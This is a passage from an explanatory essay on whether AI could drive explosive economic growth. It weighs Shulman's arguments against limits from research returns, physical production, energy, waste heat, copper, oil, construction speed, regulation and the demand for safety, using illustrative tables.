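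Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. This would quickly make up for the decline in output per researcher that Bloom's team found in chip development, but it would speed up only the thinking. Experiments would still take as long as the chemical reactions or living organisms involved require, though more capable AI might need fewer experiments because it could choose them better.

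AI companies could settle much of this question themselves. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of research labour and computing, then comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Companies would also need to publish how quickly the computing needed for a fixed task is falling. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research accelerates, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

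### When physical production can't keep up

Output could stall even if AI research accelerates, because people may not be able to build things as fast as AI can design them. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, argue that computer scientists and economists both miss this imbalance. AI can expand at the speed of computing, while physical capital and labour can't. Forecasters who apply computing trends to everything predict explosive growth, and economists who treat AI as ordinary capital predict slow change.

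According to erikschiskin's blog post *Receipts, Not Prompts*, a model by neuroscientist Konrad Kording and labour economist Ioana Marinescu divides the economy into physical production and intelligence production. If each needs the other, adding intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains, because physical production becomes the bottleneck.

The table below illustrates this idea with the weak-link formula. It shows the factor by which output grows if physical production and intelligence each account for half of the economy, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. These are round numbers for illustration, not Kording and Marinescu's estimates.

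| Growth of intelligence | Physical production unchanged | Physical production doubled | Physical production up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times |

If physical production stays the same, even unlimited intelligence only doubles output. But each doubling of physical production doubles this maximum. Once intelligence is plentiful, the economy grows as fast as its physical production, so whether growth is explosive depends on how quickly physical production can expand.

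Whether growth becomes explosive also depends on the elasticity. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks automated, but that calculation uses an elasticity of 1, which rules out bottlenecks. The article treats bottlenecks as important and finds that, with them, growth trails off unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly.

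Spending data could show which assumption is closer to the truth. If intelligence and physical production can't easily replace each other, then as AI becomes abundant, its share of spending should fall, while factories, machines and manual workers earn a larger share. If AI's share keeps rising after AI has become cheap and plentiful, the gains from more intelligence haven't levelled off yet. As in the earlier test of customers' payments, AI spending shouldn't include investment in data centres.

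Kording and Marinescu's argument is strongest for a period when AI can do office work but robots can't yet do most manual work. A company could then have a million excellent engineers but too few electricians. After full automation, machines do the manual work too, and their number can grow with investment.

### Copying workers instead of improving them

Shulman's main reply to Wiblin is that his own argument hardly relies on superhuman intelligence. Even if AI reached the level of the best people and never got any better, an economy could still double its output by doubling the number of AI workers and of the machines they use.

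Shulman compares Japan with Singapore. Japan has about 20 times as many people, and it produces much more by running more of the same kinds of businesses. The comparison is rough, because Japan produces only seven or eight times as much and the countries differ in many other ways. Shulman has better support in Erdil and Besiroglu's point that a second copy of every factory and its workforce would double output, as long as the copy can get the same materials and energy.

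Problems that no mind can solve don't weaken this argument, because human economies grow when they add workers and equipment, even though people can't predict the weather two months ahead. Wiblin's doubts about a giant brain are a good reason not to expect miracles from superintelligence, but they don't suggest that copying ordinary skilled workers would fail.

The growing difficulty of research matters more, because acceleration depends on better technology. But acceleration requires returns to research above 1 only when the number of chips is fixed and software alone improves. If the economy can also copy its machines, and doubling them doubles output, any returns above zero satisfy Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for acceleration.

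The next table shows how much this matters for an economy that starts by doubling its machines every year. It assumes that research effort grows at the same rate as the number of machines, that improvements take effect immediately, and that no other input runs short.

| Returns to research | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 12 months |
| 0.1 | 7.5 years | 6 months |
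| 0.32 (American economy) | 4.5 years | 1.6 months |

Even if research stopped producing anything useful, the economy would have about a thousand times as many machines after ten years. With the returns that Bloom's team found for the American economy, it would reach that number in less than five years. Ideas getting harder to find could therefore rule out doubling times of a month or two, but it couldn't by itself prevent growth of 30% a year.

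Copying minds without bodies would not be enough, because Kording and Marinescu's ceiling would still apply. Shulman's reply works only if robots can also build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they depend on. A company could test this on a small scale by doubling its AI workers, robots and equipment while keeping its human staff the same. If output rises by much less than double, some of the work still depends on people, or on something else the company can't copy.

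## Energy, waste heat and minerals as limits on growth

An automated economy can copy its factories and workers, but sunlight, metal ores and the Earth's ability to lose heat stay roughly fixed. Carl Shulman expects these limits to stop growth only when the economy is vastly larger than today's. That leaves open how large the economy could become, and whether scarcity would slow growth long before then.

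### Shulman's energy budget

People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, or 2,500 watts a person, counting fuel for heating, transport and industry as well as electricity. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman supposes that an advanced economy could collect 5 to 10% of this. Divided among 8 billion people, that is 1.25 to 2.5 million watts each, which he rounds down to a million.

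A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If machines were equally efficient, a million watts per person could power 50,000 artificial brains or 10,000 human-sized robots for each person.

Shulman values the brains' work at "more than $50 billion" a year for each person, but by his own inputs, 50,000 brains working 8,760 hours a year at $100 an hour would earn about $44 billion. He seems to have rounded one brain's yearly earnings up from $876,000 to $1 million. Either figure indicates how much work the energy could support, but not how rich people would be, because wages would fall.

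*Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the sunlight available on Earth at about 1.2 × 10^17 watts and the efficiency of current solar cells at around 20%. On those figures, panels would have to cover more than 40% of the planet to supply 10^16 watts, and land covers only 29%. Shulman envisions cells that are 40 or 50% efficient. At 50%, the panels would cover about a sixth of the planet, and many of them would presumably float on the oceans.

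Rob Wiblin asked why evolution had left so much energy unused. Shulman answered that plants capture about 10^14 watts, several times what people use but only around a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Most of the ocean is nearly empty of life because nutrients sink out of the sunlit water, and deserts lack water. An industrial economy can fix both problems by building pumps, which plants can't do.

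### Brains and chips

The figure of 50,000 brains assumes computers as energy-efficient as the brain, but today's computers are less efficient. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a server with eight H100 chips draws about 12 kilowatts and performs about 3 × 10^16 calculations a second. If a brain performs 10^15, as Joseph Carlsmith estimates, the server uses 400 watts for each brain it replaces. Shulman's own rule of thumb, that one H100 matches one brain, gives 1,500 watts. The table shows how many brains a million watts per person would support at these efficiencies.

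| Hardware | Watts per brain | Artificial brains per person | Yearly value at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as a brain | 20 | 50,000 | $44 billion |
| H100 server, 10^15 calculations a second per brain | 400 | 2,500 | $2.2 billion |
| H100 server, one chip per brain | 1,500 | 670 | $580 million |
| H100 server, 10^17 calculations a second per brain | 40,000 | 25 | $22 million |

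Newer chips do more work per watt than the H100, which dates from 2022, and the human brain shows that 20 watts is physically possible. The gap still matters in the early years, when energy is scarce, because at 400 watts per brain, all the energy people use today would run only about six artificial brains per person. The table also assigns the whole energy budget to artificial brains, leaving none for robots, furnaces or transport.

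### A thousandfold is ten doublings

Growing from 10^13 to 10^16 watts is a thousandfold increase, or only ten doublings. Abbot and Malani (2025) calculate in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* that world energy use grew by 2.07% a year between 1965 and 2020. The table compares that pace with faster ones.

| Growth in energy use | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
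| 2.07% a year | 34 years | 340 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 10 years |

People alive at the start of explosive growth would live to see the budget run out, whereas at the historical pace that would happen only in the time of their distant descendants.

### How much heat the Earth can lose

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. Extra heat therefore warms the Earth until it loses heat as fast as it gains it.

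The Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so 10^15 watts of added heat is about 2 watts per square metre and 10^16 watts is about 20. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the resulting warming from the balance of incoming and outgoing energy:

warming = T × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

T is the Earth's present average temperature, 288 kelvin. Q is the added heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3), and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre). The formula has a fourth root because the heat the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature.

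This formula leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground or water, which absorbs more sunlight. Balbi and Lingam therefore consider their results underestimates. The last column below roughly includes the feedbacks by assuming that waste heat causes as much warming per watt as greenhouse gases do. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 extra watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, or about 0.75°C for each extra watt per square metre.

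| Added heat | Compared with today's energy use | Per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 watts | the same | 0.04 watts | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| 3 × 10^14 watts | 15 times | 0.6 watts | 0.2°C | 0.4°C |
| 10^15 watts | 50 times | 2 watts | 0.6°C | 1.5°C |
| 10^16 watts | 500 times | 20 watts | 5.8°C | about 15°C |

The 15°C figure is very rough, because it applies a rule for modest warming to a far larger change. But even the lower figure in that row would be catastrophic. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. With feedbacks, about 4 × 10^15 watts would be enough to cause that much warming. This is 200 times today's energy use, or fewer than eight doublings.

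Abbot and Malani consider a more extreme danger, the runaway greenhouse, in which water vapor from evaporating oceans traps heat faster than the planet can lose it. Climate model estimates of the extra sunlight needed to start this range from 10% to more than 21%, equivalent to roughly 1.2 to 2.6 × 10^16 watts of waste heat. If Shulman's whole budget arrived as new heat, it would approach or exceed the lower threshold.

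In *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, the physicist Reiner Kümmel (2024) puts the ultimate thermodynamic limit to growth in the biosphere much lower, at a "heat barrier" of about 3 × 10^14 watts. That seems too strict, because it amounts to 0.6 watts per square metre, and greenhouse gases from human activity already add 2.7. Kümmel's barrier is better understood as the point where waste heat starts to affect the climate noticeably.

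An economy with abundant clean energy could also offset its waste heat by removing greenhouse gases from the air. Reversing all of today's human-caused heating, 2.7 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, would offset about 1.4 × 10^15 watts of waste heat, or 70 times present energy use.

### Why solar panels add less heat than nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor releases energy that would otherwise stay in the uranium, so all of it adds heat to the Earth. A typical plant turns about a third of that energy into electricity. The rest warms rivers, seas or air near the plant, and the electricity becomes heat wherever people use it. Each watt of nuclear electricity therefore adds about 3 watts of heat.

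Solar panels add less heat to the Earth than they absorb, because most of that sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on pale ground that reflects 30 and absorbs 70. A perfectly black panel on the same spot absorbs all 100. All of this eventually becomes heat, including the part first converted to electricity, but the Earth gains only the 30 watts that the ground used to reflect.

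The heat added per watt of electricity depends on the panel's efficiency. A panel that converts 20% of the sunlight produces 20 watts of electricity along with those 30 watts of extra heat, while one that converts half produces 50. The surface underneath matters even more, because open ocean reflects only about 6% of sunlight. The next table applies this to 10^16 watts of electricity.

| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity | Heat per square metre of the Earth | Warming without feedbacks |
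|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 3 watts | 59 watts | 16°C |
| Solar at 20% efficiency, pale ground | 1.5 watts | 29 watts | 8.5°C |
| Solar at 50% efficiency, pale ground | 0.6 watts | 12 watts | 3.5°C |
| Solar at 50% efficiency, open ocean | 0.12 watts | 2.4 watts | 0.7°C |

Nuclear power on this scale would exceed both runaway greenhouse thresholds. Efficient solar panels on the ocean might supply the same electricity with less heating than greenhouse gases cause now. But they would shade about a sixth of the planet, and a calculation of average heat can't show how that would affect marine life, winds and rainfall.

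Blocking some sunlight, with reflective particles in the air or shades in space, would help only briefly. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so offsetting 20 watts of waste heat per square metre means blocking about 8% of that sunlight. If the waste heat keeps doubling, the share that must be blocked doubles too, and it passes 100% within four doublings. Blocking sunlight would also reduce the energy supply of a solar-powered economy.

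### Can output grow without more energy?

The best-known argument that waste heat will end growth comes from Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego. UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits* explains that he starts from today's energy use of 18 trillion watts and assumes it keeps growing tenfold every century. The Earth's surface would then reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy intends this as an argument that growth in energy use must stop well before then, not as a prediction.

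His 400 years contain about 14 doublings. If energy use doubled every year, the same calculation would reach boiling point in 14 years.

Economists usually reply that output can grow without more energy. Abbot and Malani examine this with a simple identity:

growth in energy use = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

From 1965 to 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73% and output per unit of energy by 1.2%, so energy use grew by 2.07% a year. If the population stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, income per person could rise by 1.2% a year with no increase in energy use. Abbot and Malani find that plausible changes in their assumptions can move the heat limit from a few centuries away to more than a thousand years away, or remove it.

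Murphy doubts that efficiency can keep improving for that long. In Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), he acknowledges that the world economy has grown faster than energy use since 1950, but says fifty years of this don't prove it can continue forever. Lighting is approaching its theoretical maximum efficiency, and even a virtual economy needs computers and food.

Abbot and Malani have the stronger case about ordinary growth, because small yearly gains in efficiency can offset small yearly growth. But gains at the historical rate would barely slow the rise in energy use under explosive growth. If an economy grew by 30% a year while its energy efficiency improved by 1.2% a year, it would still need 28% more energy each year. Its energy use would increase a thousandfold in 28 years, compared with 26 years without the efficiency gains.

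AI might improve efficiency much faster. Making computers as efficient as brains would allow 20 to 75 times as much artificial thinking from the same energy, or four to six extra doublings. The efficiency of smelting metal and moving goods can improve far less, so GDP could keep growing after physical production had reached its limit. But each of these efficiency gains is finite. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* models an economy in which waste heat damages production, and likewise finds that growth lasts only if something reduces the heat.

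### Moving industry into space

Orbiting solar power stations that beam energy to Earth would not avoid the heat limit, because they would add energy from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet. To avoid the limit, the industry that uses the energy would have to move into space as well.

Shulman expects computing to move into space first, since a data centre there can send a drug design back to Earth without sending any material. He estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's sunlight and capacity to lose heat. That is enough for 31 more doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would still reach the limit in about three decades.

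The difficulty with solar power in space is building enough of it in time. With 20% efficient panels at the Earth's distance from the Sun, generating 10^15 watts would take about 3.7 million square kilometres of panels, an area larger than India. Radiators to cool the equipment would add about a third to that area. Even at only a kilogram per square metre, the panels would weigh 3.7 billion tonnes, roughly twice the world's yearly steel production, whereas rockets now lift a few thousand tonnes a year.

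To launch all this within a year, rocket capacity would have to grow about a millionfold, or 20 doublings. Energy use on Earth can double ten times at most. Launch capacity would therefore have to double at least twice as fast as the rest of the economy, or robots would have to build the panels from material on the Moon and asteroids, as Shulman imagines. Space is a plausible way past the Earth's limit, but forecasters can't take it for granted because nobody has yet built an industry there.

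Food, homes and other goods would still give off heat when people on Earth used them. Because each country's heat warms all the others, Shulman suggests that governments might share out heat quotas.

### Copper and other metals

Metal shortages could limit growth much earlier than waste heat. Mining companies usually dig the richest deposits first. If an ore contains half as much metal, a mine must dig and crush about twice as much rock per tonne of metal, which takes about twice as much equipment. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder uses this rule to estimate how much more equipment mines would need per tonne of metal in a larger economy.

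| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Copper | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Nickel | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Rare earths for strong magnets | 1.7 times | 4.0 times | 7.0 times |

Higher mineral costs hardly slow the economy's first few doublings. A fast-growing economy consists largely of steel, and mining is only about 4% of the supply chain for new equipment. Binder calculates that costlier minerals would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 per year.

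Copper is the bulk metal most likely to limit growth. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large, miners would be working ore with about 0.15%. Geologists expect a sharp barrier at around 0.1%, where copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort out. Its atoms are instead scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

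Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. It conducts 61% as well, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current with the same losses, but weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. The Earth's crust is roughly 8% aluminium, so the main constraint is the electricity for smelting it, about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne.

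Binder takes most of his mineral figures from the US Geological Survey, which puts copper reserves at 980 million tonnes, or about 43 years of current production. Reserves include only known deposits that companies can mine profitably now, and they grow with exploration and better technology, so the figure doesn't mean copper will run out in 43 years. In 1970 the Survey put reserves at about 280 million tonnes, and mines have since produced far more than that.

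Total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, are a better guide, and by that measure the estimate for a tenfold economy is too optimistic. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and Binder says nearly all of it is still in use. Ten times as much equipment of the same kind would need another 7.2 billion tonnes, but the estimated total on land is 5 to 6 billion. Aluminium would have to replace much of the copper before the economy had grown that much.

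Binder's claim that iron is unconstrained at any plausible scale holds for a tenfold expansion of the economy but not for Shulman's thousandfold one. Known iron ore resources exceed 800 billion tonnes, enough for 320 years of mining at today's rate. At a thousand times that rate, they would last about four months. An economy that large would have to recycle nearly all its metal and get the rest from common rock, which contains plenty of iron and aluminium but takes more energy to process than ore.

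### Oil and the cost of replacing it

Oil could run short sooner than most metals, because burning it uses it up. By Binder's figures, people have extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels and could recover another 1.5 trillion. He estimates that about a third of past production, or 500 billion barrels, went into building the equipment and structures that exist today. Quadrupling them would take three times as much oil again, which is all the remaining 1.5 trillion barrels, even if nobody used any for other purposes.

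His estimate of remaining oil is low compared with official estimates. The International Energy Agency puts technically recoverable oil at around 6 trillion barrels, though much of that is bitumen, extra-heavy oil and oil shale, which are expensive to extract. A fourfold expansion would therefore use up most of the cheaper oil, but not all oil. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal much longer. Climate change is a stronger reason than scarcity to stop burning fossil fuels.

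Replacing fossil fuels slows growth because solar panels, batteries and reactors need more equipment per unit of energy. Binder recalculates the American economy's maximum growth rate with electricity in place of all fossil fuels. Electric motors waste much less energy than combustion engines, so he assumes one unit of electricity replaces three of fuel. The table uses projected 2030 costs for the alternatives to fossil fuels.

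| Energy supply | Continuous growth rate | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.79 | 120% | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 97% | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 92% | 13 months |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas wells needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 79% | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 65% | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 57% | 18 months |

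Batteries account for most of the slowdown with solar power. Four hours of storage still wouldn't keep a factory running through the night, so an economy running only on solar power would need more batteries or leave machines idle. A real grid would mix several sources and need less storage. Prices should also keep falling as production grows, and Binder's rate for solar with batteries rises to 0.49 by 2035.

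None of these rates allows for construction delays or consumption. If delays slow a solar economy in the same proportion as in Binder's main case, its maximum rate falls from 0.45 to about 0.38. With his assumptions about saving, actual growth would be roughly 20% a year, below the threshold for explosive growth. The economy could still pass 30% if people reinvested more or if panels and batteries became much cheaper. This limit on the growth rate is a more serious obstacle than any shortage of metal, because it would apply from the economy's first doublings.

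### Which limits set a ceiling?

Copper and oil affect how fast the economy grows more than how large it can get, because it can replace them at a cost. Electrification also affects speed, adding six or seven months to each doubling in Binder's model if the power comes from nuclear plants or from solar with batteries.

Waste heat limits energy use on Earth because no invention can stop extra heat from warming the planet without reducing something else, such as sunlight or greenhouse gases. If all energy use added new heat, keeping warming below 6°C would limit it to about 200 times today's level. Energy use growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in 20 years, and energy use doubling every year would reach it in less than eight. Efficient solar panels, placed mostly on dark surfaces, could raise the limit by a few doublings before space for them started to run out. Waste heat therefore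 can't stop explosive growth from beginning, but it would end explosive growth in energy use on Earth within a few decades.

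## Whether so much building could happen, and would be allowed

Energy use on Earth could double several more times before waste heat became dangerous, but someone would have to build the power stations, and governments would have to allow it. Rob Wiblin told Carl Shulman that many people find this part of the scenario counterintuitive. If "thousands of nuclear power plants every couple of months" means 2,000 every two months, builders would finish 12,000 a year. Wiblin guessed that the world now builds about a dozen a year, a thousandth of that rate. In most recent years, fewer than ten new reactors have started up.

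### Builders that multiply with the buildings

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a thousandfold increase has already happened once. About 10 million people used to live on Earth with little more than stone hand axes, and 8 billion people now make vastly more of everything. This shows that production can grow that much, but the growth took thousands of years, so we can learn little from it about how fast production could grow.

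His next reply is better. Suppose a power plant supplies 10,000 people. A group that size could plausibly build one plant over some period, and a thousand times as many people could build a thousand in the same time. If robots do the work, the number of builders grows along with everything else.

This removes most of the thousandfold, but not all of it. In the simple model from earlier, 5% of capital wears out each year and the economy grows by 3%, so it builds new capital equal to 8% of its existing stock. To double in a year, it would have to build about 105%, which is 13 times as much relative to that stock, however large the economy is. Some of this increase would come from changing what the economy produces. In Damon Binder's calculation, construction's share of output rises from about 5% to nearly 20%. Running machines day and night would also help.

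The construction industry's record is discouraging. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) found that the average American construction worker added about 40% less value in 2020 than in 1970.

Davidson and Hadshar think AI could change this even before capable robots exist. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would tell them what to do next. They estimate that better-directed workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. The combined gain, roughly tenfold, looks more like an upper limit than a forecast, because it requires ordinary firms to match the best ones and a great many office workers to take up manual work.

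Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious about very short construction times. For the number of robots to double in five months, builders would have to finish factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar call this a 50-fold speed-up and expect it to add very large costs.

### The fastest building on record

| Case | Speed | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|
| American military aircraft, 1940–44 | From about 6,000 a year to 96,000, doubling every year | Unemployed workers, women new to paid work, converted car factories |
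| Tesla's Shanghai factory, 2019 | 168 working days by Tesla's count, or about eight months | Chinese builders and materials, a car already in production in California, imported parts |
| xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, 2024 | 100,000 chips running in 122 days, according to xAI | An empty factory building, chips made in Taiwan, gas turbines on trailers |
| Chinese solar power, 2025 | Capacity up by about 35% in a year | Panel factories built earlier, an electricity grid that runs mostly on other sources |

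All four cases drew workers, materials or equipment from a larger economy, which a whole economy can't do.

The Second World War comes closest to a test of how fast a whole economy can expand. American shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, from about 230 days to 42. But US real GDP grew much more slowly than aircraft production, rising 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Even that growth used up reserves that a country can draw on only once. Unemployment fell from about 15% in 1940 to about 1% in 1944, and carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942.

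The wartime expansion of production in the United States was one of the most determined in history, and growth never reached 20% a year, let alone 30%. But the country ran out of workers, a limit that full automation would remove. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China has grown by about 15% in its best years, so explosive growth would need only double that rate, which they find believable if AI also helps with the expansion. US wartime growth was a little faster than China's, so the gap from there to 30% is slightly smaller.

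Companies now build large data centres almost as fast as xAI built the first Colossus. Epoch AI put the capacity of its successor, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, roughly 18 months after xAI bought the site. These projects show how quickly a rich company can assemble equipment made by others, but the factories that make the chips take years to build.

China's solar industry is the best evidence that Wiblin's example of nuclear plants exaggerates the problem. China added about 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. Over a year, Chinese panels average about 13% of their maximum output, so the new ones generate as much electricity as about 45 large reactors. Adding the equivalent of 12,000 reactors a year would require a rate about 260 times higher, or eight doublings.

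Judging by the monthly figures, the builders could have gone faster. They installed about 93 gigawatts in May 2025, to finish projects before new ones lost their guaranteed prices on 1 June, and about 14 in June. China's factories can make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, but the country's solar industry association forecast only 180 to 240 gigawatts of new capacity at home for 2026. Pricing rules and the grid were holding back installation more than any shortage of panels or workers.

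### Why nuclear power stalled

Nuclear power is the standard example of politics stopping a useful technology. Optimists in 1954 expected electricity "too cheap to meter", but nuclear's share of the world's energy has been flat since the 1990s, as The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out. The essay also notes that London's underground trains still have drivers, although the technology to replace some or all of them has existed for decades. It adds that housing, energy, transport and health care, which make up over a third of American GDP, all combine heavy regulation with complicated physical work.

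Rules on homes and hospitals would hold back GDP more than physical output, but factories can't multiply without energy and transport.

Shulman agrees that regulators have treated nuclear power badly. He says that it was already much safer than fossil fuels when safety rules made it too expensive in most countries, and he thinks Germany and Japan overreacted to the Fukushima accident. But he sees three reasons to expect AI to go differently:

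- Reactors offered only somewhat cheaper electricity and cleaner air, while an automated economy could multiply a country's income many times over.
- France built a large nuclear industry but couldn't supply electricity to the whole world. An automated economy could sell its goods anywhere and keep expanding.
- No country lost the Cold War because it had too few nuclear power stations.

He thinks nuclear weapons are a better comparison. Every great power either built them or relied on an ally that had them. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same comparison and conclude that controls on AI would resemble arms control, which exists but works imperfectly.

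The comparison with nuclear weapons also supports the view that governments could prevent explosive growth. Arms control didn't eliminate nuclear weapons, but it helped reduce the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today. Similarly, governments could prevent explosive growth without stopping automation, as long as they kept the economy from doubling in less than about two and a half years.

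### Places that say yes

Shulman expects some governments to welcome construction that others forbid, citing Dubai and China's fast-growing cities. He argues that if American rules kept incomes from rising to a million dollars a person, the United Arab Emirates could allow the factories and become a hundred times richer. Other countries would see this and relax their own rules.

If solar panels with 20% efficiency covered the whole of a haven such as the United Arab Emirates, they would supply roughly 4 trillion watts. That is around 200 times the electricity the country uses now, so a hundredfold increase is conceivable. But 4 trillion watts is only a fifth of the energy the world uses today, so the growth would have to spread to matter globally. Shulman imagines it moving to trading partners, then to the oceans and into space.

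The haven would also need to import chips and machines at first. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to many countries, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. A few governments could therefore delay the haven considerably.

It is less clear whether governments could keep such restrictions in place. Erdil and Besiroglu write that Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Britain eventually repealed the bans. Chip-printing machines are the size of a bus, though, so they are much harder to smuggle than a drawing of a loom, and few people know how to run them.

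Shulman adds that AI could provide cheap lawyers to get builders through the paperwork, but opponents could use them too. The Gradient quotes the journalist Callum Williams, who notes that someone opposing a planning application can use GPT-4 to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which somebody then has to answer. Cheap legal work would help builders where officials must decide by a deadline, but would help objectors where every new objection delays the decision.

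### Fear of falling behind

Military rivalry is the strongest pressure in Shulman's account. A country with a far larger automated economy could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and swarms of small drones to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. It might disarm a rival without serious losses. He says the coalition's losses in the 1991 Gulf War were hundreds of times smaller than Iraq's, largely because of guided weapons.

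The faster economies could grow, the more pressure this puts on countries to join the race. If economies double every year, a country two years behind has a quarter of its rival's output, which is alarming but may still be enough to deter an attack. If they double every month, a country one year behind has less than a four-thousandth of its rival's output. The argument is therefore weaker for the annual doubling that today's production methods might allow than for Shulman's monthly doubling.

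Rivalry between countries could also slow growth. Wiblin notes that a country might see its rival's advance as almost a hostile act. If it attacked its rival's power stations and chip factories instead of trying to catch up, the rival's economy would stop doubling.

### Would richer people choose to stop?

Wiblin also doubted that people getting rich so fast would want to keep up the pace. They would have more to lose, and people tend to spend more on safety as they get richer.

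Charles Jones worked out this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption at a rate g but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with v at about 6 for the United States. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life is worth more in comparison, so v rises. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk, people should stop when v reaches 10.

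How soon that happens depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in the earlier saving formula. When η is 1, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of income (with today's income as 1), so it reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies first. When η is 2, v equals 7 times income, minus 1, and people stop after four and a half years, when they are less than 60% richer.

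The next table applies the model to explosive growth and adds η = 1.35, the average in the survey of economists mentioned earlier. Each entry gives people's income when they stop, compared with today's, and the time it takes to reach it.

| Yearly growth | Yearly risk | η = 1 | η = 1.35 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 55 times, 40 years | 2.9 times, 11 years | 1.6 times, 4.5 years |
| 30% | 1% | No practical limit | 30 times, 13 years | 3.9 times, 5 years |
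| 100% | 1% | No practical limit | 400 times, 9 years | 10 times, 3 years |
| 100% | 7% | 55 times, 6 years | 2.9 times, 18 months | 1.6 times, 8 months |

The income at which people would stop growth depends only on the ratio of growth to risk. If faster growth brought no extra danger, people would let the economy grow much larger before stopping. If the danger rose in proportion to the growth rate, as in the last row, they would stop at the same income as with 10% growth, but sooner. In most of these cases people would still choose explosive growth for a while, so demand for safety is a better explanation for why explosive growth might end early than for why it would never start.

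The stopping point could be further away if AI also improved people's health. Jones finds that people would accept much more risk if AI lengthened their lives, because they would then be trading one chance of dying against another. Shulman similarly thinks voters would want growth to continue if they knew it would soon cure the diseases that are killing people.

The more serious problem is that Jones's model has one decision-maker for all of humanity. A country that stops alone gives up all its own growth but removes only part of the risk, because other countries carry on. Each country could therefore refuse to stop first, even if it wanted everyone to stop.

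Shulman takes the demand for safety seriously. He compares growth at full speed to having a single election for the whole Industrial Revolution, with a prime minister who took office in 1800 still in power today. He has "reasonable hope" that countries would avoid the maximum speed, and thinks even people who favour fast growth might accept an economy that doubles every year instead of every month. But doubling every year is still explosive growth. He doubts that governments would slow growth much further, although he says he is happy to argue about whether the odds are 10% or 90%.

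### The restraints of 2026

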